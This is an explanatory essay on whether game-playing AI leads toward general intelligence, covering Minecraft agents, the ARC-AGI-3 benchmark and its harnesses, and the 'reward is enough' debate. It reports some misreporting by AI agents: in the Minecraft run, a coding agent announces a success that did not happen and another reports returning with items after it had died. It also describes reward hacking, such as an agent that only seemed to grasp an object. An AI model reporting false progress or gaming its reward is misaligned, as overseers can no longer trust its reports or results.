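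The researchers put the 100 million steps at about 100 days of game time, but at 20 steps a second they come to about 58 days. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* gives the figure as nine days of continuous play, but that is how long the training took on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once.

### An easier version of the game

The agent learned from scratch, but in a version of Minecraft that the researchers had made easier to learn. In the ordinary game, breaking a block can mean holding down a mouse button for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would hold it down for 400 steps in a row less than once in 10⁵⁵⁹ attempts. Hafner and colleagues therefore made blocks break within a few steps. They argue that learning to hold down a button is not what makes Minecraft interesting for AI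 research. This is reasonable, since the other three methods played the same version and still failed.

The agent could also craft an item with a single action, whereas a human player has to drag materials around a menu. It received a 64-by-64-pixel image, along with exact counts of everything it was carrying and a record of the most it had held of each item, which showed the milestones it had reached.

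### Learning from 70,000 hours of video

OpenAI had reached diamonds a few months before DreamerV3 by using human play, without simplifying the controls. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) started from online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers recorded 1,962 hours of play by paid players, including their key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it had not seen. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network on the labelled video to imitate the players.

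The imitator could chop down trees and sometimes make a crafting table. It then trained further by imitating videos about the early game, followed by RL with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After this training, it found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games, while human players with the same goal found them in 15%. It made the pickaxe itself in 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for people.

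RL alone earned almost no reward in this version of the game. Getting a log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, and even an agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed only once in 2⁶⁰ attempts. The human videos got the agent past this obstacle, as faster block breaking did for DreamerV3. The RL stage covered about 14 billion frames, or 22 years of play. VPT therefore needed far more experience than DreamerV3, but it played a harder version of the game and succeeded much more often.

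*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its agent, Dreamer 4, attempts the diamond task with mouse, keyboard and ordinary crafting menus, but learns only from a fixed collection of recorded experience and from practice inside its world model. The method is motivated by robotics, where a half-trained machine's mistakes could be dangerous.

### One set of settings for more than 150 tasks

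The team added Minecraft late in the DreamerV3 project, when the method was already working on other tasks, and kept the usual settings. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including 57 Atari games, the 16 Procgen games and simulated robots. Researchers normally have to adjust a learning method for each new kind of task, partly because rewards can differ in size by a factor of thousands.

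DQN had dealt with this by counting every gain as +1, whatever its size. Hafner and colleagues use a compressed scale instead:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

On this scale, 1 becomes 0.69 and 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the larger number no longer dominates training. The researchers also divide large returns by their typical range, so that the same amount of exploration works for games with high or low scores. They leave small returns unchanged because enlarging them would mostly amplify noise.

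Hafner told Scientific American that Dreamer "marks a significant step towards general AI systems". The article describes the wider aim as applying knowledge from one domain to new situations. DreamerV3 is a general method, more convenient and more widely tested than DQN, but it did not do that. The agent that found diamonds could not play Pong, because DreamerV3 learns a separate world model and policy for each task, as Luo and colleagues point out.

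Jeff Clune, who had worked on VPT, told the magazine in April 2025 that killing the Ender Dragon was an even bigger target. Agents killed the dragon about a year and a half later, but they had not learned the game by practising it.

### Four coding agents and one paragraph of instructions

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of a coding agent in a new, randomly generated world. The agent runs on Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon and normally does software work. The only instructions about the game were one paragraph, which told the agents to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode and left them to divide the work among themselves.

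Each agent controlled its character by writing short programs, without seeing the screen or pressing any keys. The programs used Mineflayer, an open-source library with commands for basic actions such as digging, crafting and attacking, and an add-on that finds a walking route to a given point. A program could, for example, walk the character to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. After each program ran, the agent read the text it returned, which gave the character's position, its health, what it had found or the error that had stopped the program, and then wrote the next one. Half the programs ran for less than about 34 seconds.

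Voyager, a language-model agent from 2023, also played Minecraft by writing programs with Mineflayer, but its designers added a system that proposed suitable tasks and a library for storing skills. Faldor and colleagues added no such tools for the game. Their agents had Minecraft's built-in chat and a shared memory for notes, which they also use for other work.

The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then it had run 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and its members had died 605 times. Players who die drop what they were carrying and return to life at their bed. Using the model up to that point would have cost about $520 at the introductory list price, or twice that at the standard price.

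### Triangulating the stronghold

Players reach the dragon through a portal in an underground stronghold. They find the stronghold by throwing Eyes of Ender, objects that fly a short way toward the nearest one. One throw gives only a direction, so the agent janesick threw two from different places. Its program recorded the position of each eye every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines of flight would meet.

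The first line started at x = 17.5, z = −164.5. For every block travelled, it went 0.3237 blocks in the x direction and −0.9461 in the z direction. After t₁ blocks, a point on this line is therefore at

x = 17.5 + 0.3237 × t₁

z = −164.5 − 0.9461 × t₁

The second throw gives two similar equations with its own distance, t₂. The lines have the same x and z where they cross, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives a t₁ of about 1,280 blocks and a crossing at x = 432, z = −1,376. The portal room was at x = 463, z = −1,406, so the estimate was off by √(31² + 30²), or about 43 blocks, which is small for a distance of more than a kilometre.

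The portal needed twelve eyes, and an agent called auratian drowned on the way while carrying all of them. A dead player's dropped items soon vanish, so auratian and janesick each sent the position and the deadline to a teammate, bulicame, who picked up the eyes with two and a half minutes to spare. The portal was working 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run.

### Pillars of dirt

The fight took longer than everything before it, and the dragon killed members of the team 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer and wrote rules for one another, such as attacking only when it had landed. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void below its island. This left no players in the area, so the game unloaded it and the dragon reset. Human players also make this jump to get home quickly.

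About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. It also worked out that the agents could reach them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt to climb up beside a pillar, punching the crystal, and digging back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten over the next four hours and forty minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

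The crystals are a standard part of the fight, so Gemini's pretraining data very probably covered them. Yet the team fought for more than seven hours before acting on this knowledge. Having the knowledge did not ensure that an agent would use it when it was needed.

### Roles, notes and corrections

Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour, and another, auratian, replied within a minute with a different plan. The agents soon settled into roles, with gyldenia gathering food and supplies, bulicame looking for diamonds, janesick making tools and auratian preparing the portal to the Nether, a dangerous region with materials they needed.

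They also shared what they learned. After 19 minutes, gyldenia warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later included a small function with the fix in their programs, 655 in total. They also recorded the coordinates of chests and dangers in their shared notes. When a fireball destroyed some dropped items, auratian posted a rule for preventing it, and janesick then explained the cause.

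Some messages corrected false reports. One of auratian's programs announced a success that had not happened, and two minutes later auratian retracted the claim, saying "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

### What the dragon run shows

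The run shows that general coding agents can work toward one goal for more than a day, through thousands of dependent steps and hundreds of failures, and turn what they know about a game into working programs. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The run used Easy difficulty, on which monsters do less damage and players can't starve to death. Mineflayer gives exact information about nearby blocks, even those hidden behind solid rock. Playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. The table compares these conditions with those of the diamond experiments.

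| | DreamerV3 | VPT | Gemini 4 Argon team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the game | Small image, plus inventory and health as numbers | Screen image | Text, including exact positions |
| Controls | 25 actions, with one-step crafting and fast block breaking | Mouse and keyboard | Programs that call a library |
| Knowledge from people | None, apart from the choice of rewards | 70,000 hours of video | Text about Minecraft and Mineflayer |
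| Practice in the game | About 58 days per agent | About 22 years of RL | About 27 hours for each of four agents |
| Result | Diamond in 0.4% of games | Diamond in almost 20% of games | Dragon killed in the only reported run |

This was the first run the researchers tried, so they did not pick it from a series of failures, but a single run can't show how often such a team would succeed. The agents also had a web search tool. None of their game programs contacted a website, and they mentioned no web source in their chat, which suggests that they relied on memory, though they could have searched outside those programs.

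The run also does not show that teamwork was necessary. A month earlier, a single agent based on Claude Opus 5 had killed the dragon on Normal difficulty, though it had 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The researchers did not try one Gemini agent alone, so nobody knows how much the roles and shared notes contributed.

### Does "emergent" mean the same in both cases?

Faldor and colleagues call the team's roles, notes, tools, rescues and corrections emergent, which is right in the everyday sense that nobody scripted them. But they arose differently from the tunnel in Breakout and the teamwork in hide-and-seek, which developed because training rewarded what worked. The Gemini agents received no reward during the run. They divided up the work after ten minutes, with hardly any experience of the game to learn from, so this habit must have come from the model's earlier training, which included a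 lot of text about how people organise themselves.

The agents' instructions also explain part of the behaviour. Every agent had instructions to record lessons in the shared memory, build reusable tools, check results and report honestly, but these did not mention roles or rescues.

The dirt pillars also had a human precedent. Baker and colleagues reported in 2022 that their network had learned from videos how to climb by jumping and placing blocks beneath itself. Like Move 37, the pillars would count as emergent only if they departed from human examples. Using a pillar to reach the crystals may have been a new idea for auratian, but the text that Gemini learned from probably already included it.

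DreamerV3 has the better claim to emergent behaviour, because it had no human examples and so must have discovered everything its rewards did not specify. But it discovered things Minecraft players already know. The Gemini team did far more in the game, though most of what it did probably came from people.

The team came closest to learning by trial and error when it developed rules for fighting the dragon. After dying, the agents wrote down why and changed what they did. They recorded what they learned in notes and programs, and the network itself did not change. The researchers did not test the agents in a version of Minecraft with altered recipes or a dragon that behaved differently, which would show how much they can learn this way when their prior knowledge is wrong.

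### The four tests in Minecraft

DreamerV3 played every game in a new world, so it could not succeed by memorising a map. But its training worlds varied in the same way, and the diamond experiments did not test it with changed rules or graphics. The Gemini team played in one world under one set of rules.

DreamerV3 shows that a general method can learn a much wider range of tasks than earlier ones did, though it trains a new agent for each task. The Gemini agent is closer to a general agent, since the same program does software work and plays Minecraft. But its developers say the run does not test whether it could play a game it had never seen.

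The Gemini agents also have abilities outside games, but the run is not evidence that playing games produced them. Instead, the agents' programming skill and knowledge from text carried over into Minecraft. A system that had become fairly general by other means could then play a hard game, and this matters more than the dragon's defeat to the question of whether playing games leads toward general intelligence.

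DreamerV3's 58 days of play are about 4,000 times as long as an experienced player needs to find a diamond, though that player has already learned the game. The Gemini team's four agents played at the same time for 27 hours, or about 109 hours in total, compared with a median of 45 hours for human players on the website HowLongToBeat. The agents' hours don't include Gemini's earlier learning about Minecraft and programming.

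## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goals

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of original puzzle games without instructions or stated goals. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. Nobody has written guides to the benchmark's hidden games, whereas the Gemini agents in Minecraft could draw on years of writing about that game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the best language models scored below 1%. By November one model had reached 100%, but with a harness that the foundation does not use for its standard comparison.

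### The games and the people who tested them

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions are no advantage. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. In the public game ls20, for example, the player has to move around a map, transform a symbol to match another object, and then bring the symbol to that object. A language model receives the grid as text and is told in a short prompt that it is playing a game and should win.

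The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists the few things the designers assumed players would know: that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, that shapes have insides and symmetries, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of real things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that each game differed from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

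ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. ARC Prize uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models and keeps the other half for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as official results, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

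To measure human performance, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game once, for up to 30 minutes, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level. The headline claim in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that "humans score 100%" is based on this requirement, and does not mean that a typical person can complete every game. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

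### A score based on actions

The score reflects Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and the middle one sets the human baseline. The agent's score for the level is

level score = (baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An agent that takes 25 scores (20/25)² = 0.64, and one that takes 40 scores 0.25. At 100 actions, five times the baseline, the official test stops the agent. An agent that finds a two-action shortcut gets only 1.15, so one lucky exploit can't dominate the result. (The printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would give a maximum of about 1.32, but the text of the technical report gives 115%.)

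Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. If an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 0.64 on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64 + 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 57%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

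Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for many pages before a move, or try out a thousand moves in its own simulation, without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game an agent needs, not how much computation it uses.

### StochasticGoose: learning from scratch during play

The first competition took place in the summer of 2025, with three public and three hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that StochasticGoose, an agent from Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58% and 18 completed levels. StochasticGoose was a small convolutional network that started with no knowledge of games. It used RL during play to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those more often. In the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

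Choosing actions that are likely to change the picture is more efficient than acting at random, but a change is not necessarily progress. StochasticGoose used 255,964 actions, about 14,000 for every level it completed. An agent called Fluxonian, which combined a language model with a small programming language, completed only five levels but still scored 8.04% because it used far fewer actions. The organisers admitted that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search.

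This approach is unlikely to score well on the full benchmark. Under the preview's scoring, as ARC Prize described it, an agent that took 500 actions where people took 50 would get 10% for the level. The full benchmark squares that ratio, which reduces the score to 1%, and it stops agents at five times the human baseline, so this agent would not finish the level. The designers also aimed to exclude levels that random play solves more than once in 10,000 attempts. On the first level of ls20, one of the preview games, random play succeeds once in 355. StochasticGoose is the agent in this benchmark most like the Atari agents, and it shared their weakness of needing a great deal of experience.

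### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When the full benchmark appeared, language models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the hidden games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

The large jump came in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries over only the notes that a model writes in its replies. Astra scored 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

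In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it excludes anyone who gave up or got stuck. ARC Prize found that once the leading models have worked out a game, they usually play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient, because even a successful program might have to explore much more.

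*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% after its release in November. The table compares results with the two kinds of harness.

| Model | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
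| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The best model with the standard harness is therefore Claude Fable 5.2, made by Anthropic.

Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### How Astra wrote down the rules

Astra's notes show why it needed so few actions. In a game called s5i5, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Each step gives the number of a mechanism's colour and then its target length, in the order Astra meant to carry them out. Astra also noted which cell to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a different game, it recorded the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

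With notes like these, Astra could work out the result of a sequence of moves before making any of them. Astra wrote down usable, human-readable rules after exploring briefly, whereas DreamerV3 needed millions of steps to learn a model of its world. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and compact.

When Astra had a harness that let it run code, it turned its rules into software. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for guards on patrol, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This check matters because an agent that plans with a wrong rule can waste many moves before it notices.

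In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness to make models play this way. The models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against everything observed so far, and used it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games, but the researchers ran Fable 5 only on games where Opus had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

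The standard harness's prompt contains no instruction to use special notation, so Astra developed its shorthand without being told to. As with the division of labour in Minecraft, the habit probably came from earlier training, but applying it to these games was new.

### Open systems on a single graphics processor

Entrants in the foundation's 2026 competition had to publish their systems and run them without internet access on limited hardware, whereas commercial models run in large data centres. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% in the results of 4 December. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

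In June, Tufa Labs won an interim prize with The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as a successor in spirit to StochasticGoose. Its approach is completely different. The Duck is built on Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, and treats a game as a programming problem. The harness puts the state of the game into Python variables, and the model reasons, runs code, makes a move, looks at the result and starts again. The model can view the board as an image or as text, or use a tool that divides the board into regions. The harness deletes the oldest messages so that the agent can keep going indefinitely.

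The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and that the model did better when it could improvise. The team attributed its progress to better language models and to giving them images as well as text.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which relied more on written records. The model tests an idea about a game with a few moves, then files it under confirmed rules or rejected hypotheses. It keeps these files and reusable programs when its conversation becomes too long. The model does not train on the test games. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, within nine hours on one graphics processor. Frieder credits many small improvements, none of them decisive on its own.

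These systems also learn by trial and error, but they revise what they have written, whereas StochasticGoose changed a network. A language model starts with some information about what a wall, a switch or a key might do, so it can rule out most explanations before it tries anything.

### Which harness is the fair test?

ARC Prize's original policy barred specially designed harnesses from its official leaderboard. A harness can contain its designers' own solutions, in which case the score partly measures human intelligence. In one of the foundation's tests, researchers built harnesses for three public games and tried them on others. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

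OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that two settings in the standard harness also affected the result. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the early moves from which the model had learned the rules. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

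ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and says they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the model as having saturated the benchmark at 99.9%, a score achieved with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard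 harness.

The adapter seems the fairer test for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next. Unlike harnesses built for the benchmark, it contains no information about ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can use the same features. Losing reasoning between moves cannot fully explain the result, since Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games even with its reasoning preserved.

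The standard harness is still a worthwhile test, because a model that knows it will lose its reasoning can write better notes. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that this is possible. But the same conditions can be harder for some models than for others, since models trained to rely on preserved reasoning will lose more performance without it.

Other harnesses add far more than memory. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and credits the design of the whole system. Such results are useful for building capable agents, but it is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the model.

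### What ARC Prize concludes about general intelligence

The foundation calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but adds that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Chollet reviewed this statement before publication. TNW quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". They had said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so their position predates Astra's result.

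Their reason is that the test is narrow. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a definite end, and nothing changes until the player acts. Many human skills have none of these features. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

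The result does cast doubt on a claim in the April 2026 technical report, which argued that language models' reasoning was still tied to subjects where they had enough knowledge and where their developers could check answers automatically. Astra later mastered games designed to depend on as little learned knowledge as possible.

A defender of the claim could suppose that Astra had practised on many similar games. Developers can generate such games and check automatically whether a model has won. The foundation believes that something similar happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without being told it. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games differ from its public ones, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation for Astra's score, but the score alone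 cannot rule out training on a wide range of similar games. Even with such training, Astra would have had to work out each hidden game's rules and goal during play.

### Applying the four tests

Each new level in ARC-AGI-3 changes the layout and combines earlier rules in new ways, so the benchmark tests how well an agent handles small changes to a game. With its reasoning preserved, Astra handled nearly all of these changes. The scores do not measure how it would respond if a rule it had learned stopped working halfway through a game.

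These are the best results on new games described so far. The XLand agent was given its goal, and AdA practised on billions of related tasks. Astra had to discover both the rules and the goal of each game, and the designers had tried to make the games unlike any others. The games still share a grid, a small set of controls and a turn-based format, so success at them is not evidence of success at games that need quick reactions, where GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly.

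Astra is the first of these agents to need less practice in a new game than people do. Practice here means only moves made in the game, not what Astra or the human testers had learned beforehand.

The leading models also have many abilities outside games, but they did not get them by playing ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that the organisers attribute success in these games and in recent AI proofs in mathematics, among them the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to a common set of abilities that includes exploration, memory and planning. The resemblance is plausible, since a mathematician also tests guesses and keeps track of what has failed. An experiment like SPIRAL, but with these games, would be needed to show that practising them improves mathematics.

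## The arguments over whether game-playing is a step toward general intelligence

People have argued about games and general intelligence since the early chess programs, and GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 has not ended the argument. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believe that an agent pursuing reward in a rich enough world would have to become generally intelligent. Opponents answer that practice can produce skill without intelligence, that solving an easy part of a problem may not help solve the rest, and that people start a game with knowledge these agents lack. Others think that AI researchers got training methods from games, but that the broad abilities of current models came mostly from text.

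### Reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue roughly as follows:

1. In an environment as complex as the natural world, an agent cannot collect much reward without perception, memory, planning, language, social skills and the other abilities that people call intelligence.
2. An agent that maximises its reward there must therefore have these abilities, even if nobody rewards them separately.
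3. A sufficiently powerful RL agent could learn to maximise its reward by trial and error.
4. Such an agent would therefore be generally intelligent.

The main example in "Reward is Enough" is a squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger. To do that, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would likewise benefit from understanding conversation, because this could help it predict the next mess.

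Silver, Sutton, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup claim that many different rewards would lead to much the same abilities. This goes further than the trivial claim that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly. Even an agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, using vehicles and persuading people to help.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence from games is AlphaZero. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own methods, and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, yet it learned all of these skills together. It also learned to balance influence against territory, which nobody had formalised satisfactorily. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the world an animal lives in.

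Most researchers test generalisation by whether an agent can move from one task to another, but Silver and colleagues define it as adapting to new situations during a single long life in one complex world. An animal, for example, meets a new tree every day and may be injured or face a drought. Under this definition, the failures of the Atari agents don't count against the hypothesis, because Pong never changes and an agent can maximise its reward there without being able to adapt.

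But those failures do show a difficulty with the first premise, which is that it is hard to know in advance what an environment requires. Pong seems to require watching the ball, and CoastRunners seems to require racing, yet agents scored well without doing either. A richer environment removes some shortcuts but adds others. The pebble collector might build a company, or it might find a machine that makes round pebbles and simply collect them there.

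### Can one number stand for every goal?

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to the assumption that reward is a scalar, or single number. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and a useful machine would have to balance several goals too. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals, but some reasonable compromises do not score highest under any weighting.

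Suppose a delivery robot can drive in three ways. Driving fast scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, driving slowly scores 0 and 10, and driving moderately scores 4 and 4. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

reward = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

Moderate driving gets 4 whatever the value of w. Fast driving gets 10w and slow driving gets 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The robot will therefore never drive moderately, although its owner may want some of both.

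This example is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single-number rewards. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the moderate option gets 4 and the others get 0. XLand combined the parts of its goals in a similar way. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent some preferences, such as always putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. That is true if safety can vary continuously, but if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, a weighted sum can represent this preference by giving safety a large enough weight.

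Their point about changing priorities is harder to answer. An agent that keeps separate estimates for speed and safety can switch to a different compromise as soon as its owner asks for one, but an agent that has only ever received the combined number has no record of how much came from each, and may have to learn again.

Biology supports both sides. Vamplew and colleagues describe brains as having many drives, whose relative importance changes as the animal gets hungry or thirsty. But they accept that evolution produced these drives while selecting only for reproduction, and that an artificial agent might develop internal rewards from a single external one. They argue instead that designing several rewards directly would be easier and safer. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it doesn't refute the original hypothesis as a claim about what is possible.

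Vamplew and colleagues also doubt that anyone could design a suitable reward. Even if a squirrel can be described as maximising "survival", an engineer would still not know how to write a reward that produces its behaviour. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. An agent may need great intelligence to collect pebbles on that scale, but nobody would want to build it.

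### A hypothesis that is hard to test

In *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Herbert Roitblat called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He objected that its proponents offered no specific evidence and kept repeating that known solutions were consistent with it. Lecture slides from McGill University describe the paper more favourably, as a thought experiment.

The objection is strong because the hypothesis does not say how rich an environment has to be. The hide-and-seek agents learned to build shelters, but this did not help them when they had to build one around a cylinder. A defender can say that the arena was too simple, and could say so again if a much richer arena gave the same result. Without an independent measure of richness, no failure can refute the hypothesis. An agent that became generally intelligent with a simple reward and no human data could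 still support it, but nobody has reported one.

The third premise also leaves out how much experience an agent would need, and Silver and colleagues say they offer no guarantee about this. In the version of Minecraft that VPT played, an agent that attacked at random half the time would need about 3.7 billion years on average to make the 60 attacks in a row that produce a log. The reward for a log is "enough" in the sense that an agent maximising it would chop down trees, but in practice this agent would never receive the reward and so could not learn from it.

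Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward, for example by predicting what it will see next, building a model of its world or watching other agents. DreamerV3's results support this, since its performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct images. But it still needed 12 intermediate rewards and faster block breaking to find a diamond in Minecraft.

The only known case of general intelligence suggests that producing it through reward could take a great deal of training. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as a possible reward signal and say it may explain how a baby's brain is set up at birth. If so, human intelligence is the product of all of evolution, and a human lifetime is only the last part of that process. The game results of 2026 don't test their hypothesis, because the most general agents started with human text.

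### The Era of Experience

Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, made a more practical case. It runs like this:

1. Imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people know, and the supply of useful human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out.
2. Experience has no such limit, because an agent that gets better also generates better data.
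3. Agents can now act in the real world through computers, and the world supplies many measurable results that can serve as rewards.
4. Agents that learn mainly from experience will therefore surpass people in many fields.

Silver and Sutton concede in their essay that game-playing agents never moved from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. Researchers largely turned to language models, which were far more versatile but could not discover knowledge for themselves as AlphaZero had in chess and Go. Silver and Sutton want to combine that versatility with the ability to discover new knowledge.

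They propose agents that learn continuously over months or years, whereas a chatbot typically starts afresh with each conversation. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an action. For example, someone who eats a cake can reward a recipe that no expert would have chosen from reading it. A health assistant might be rewarded for changes in a user's heart rate, sleep and exercise, and how much each of these counts would gradually change according to the user's satisfaction.

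The third premise is the weakest, because rewarding measurable results encourages reward hacking. Silver and Sutton suggest using exam results to reward an agent that teaches Spanish, but such an agent could learn to prepare students for the exam and little else. They expect user complaints to correct bad rewards over time, but admit that this is not guaranteed. User feedback can also be wrong, since the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object had been trained on human judgments.

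Real-world experience is also slow to gather. The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games, which was feasible because many ran at once. Nobody can run hundreds of millions of drug trials. Silver and Sutton themselves say this delay could slow AI's improvement.

Their first premise has held up better. Dharna and colleagues cite examples from games as evidence that RL can produce new knowledge rather than merely recombine human examples. The AI proofs of 2026 show that AI can go beyond existing human mathematics. But general models that first learned from text are doing much of this work. The results favour training on human data followed by trial and error, and do not show that trial and error could replace the human data.

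### What Silver and Sutton are building

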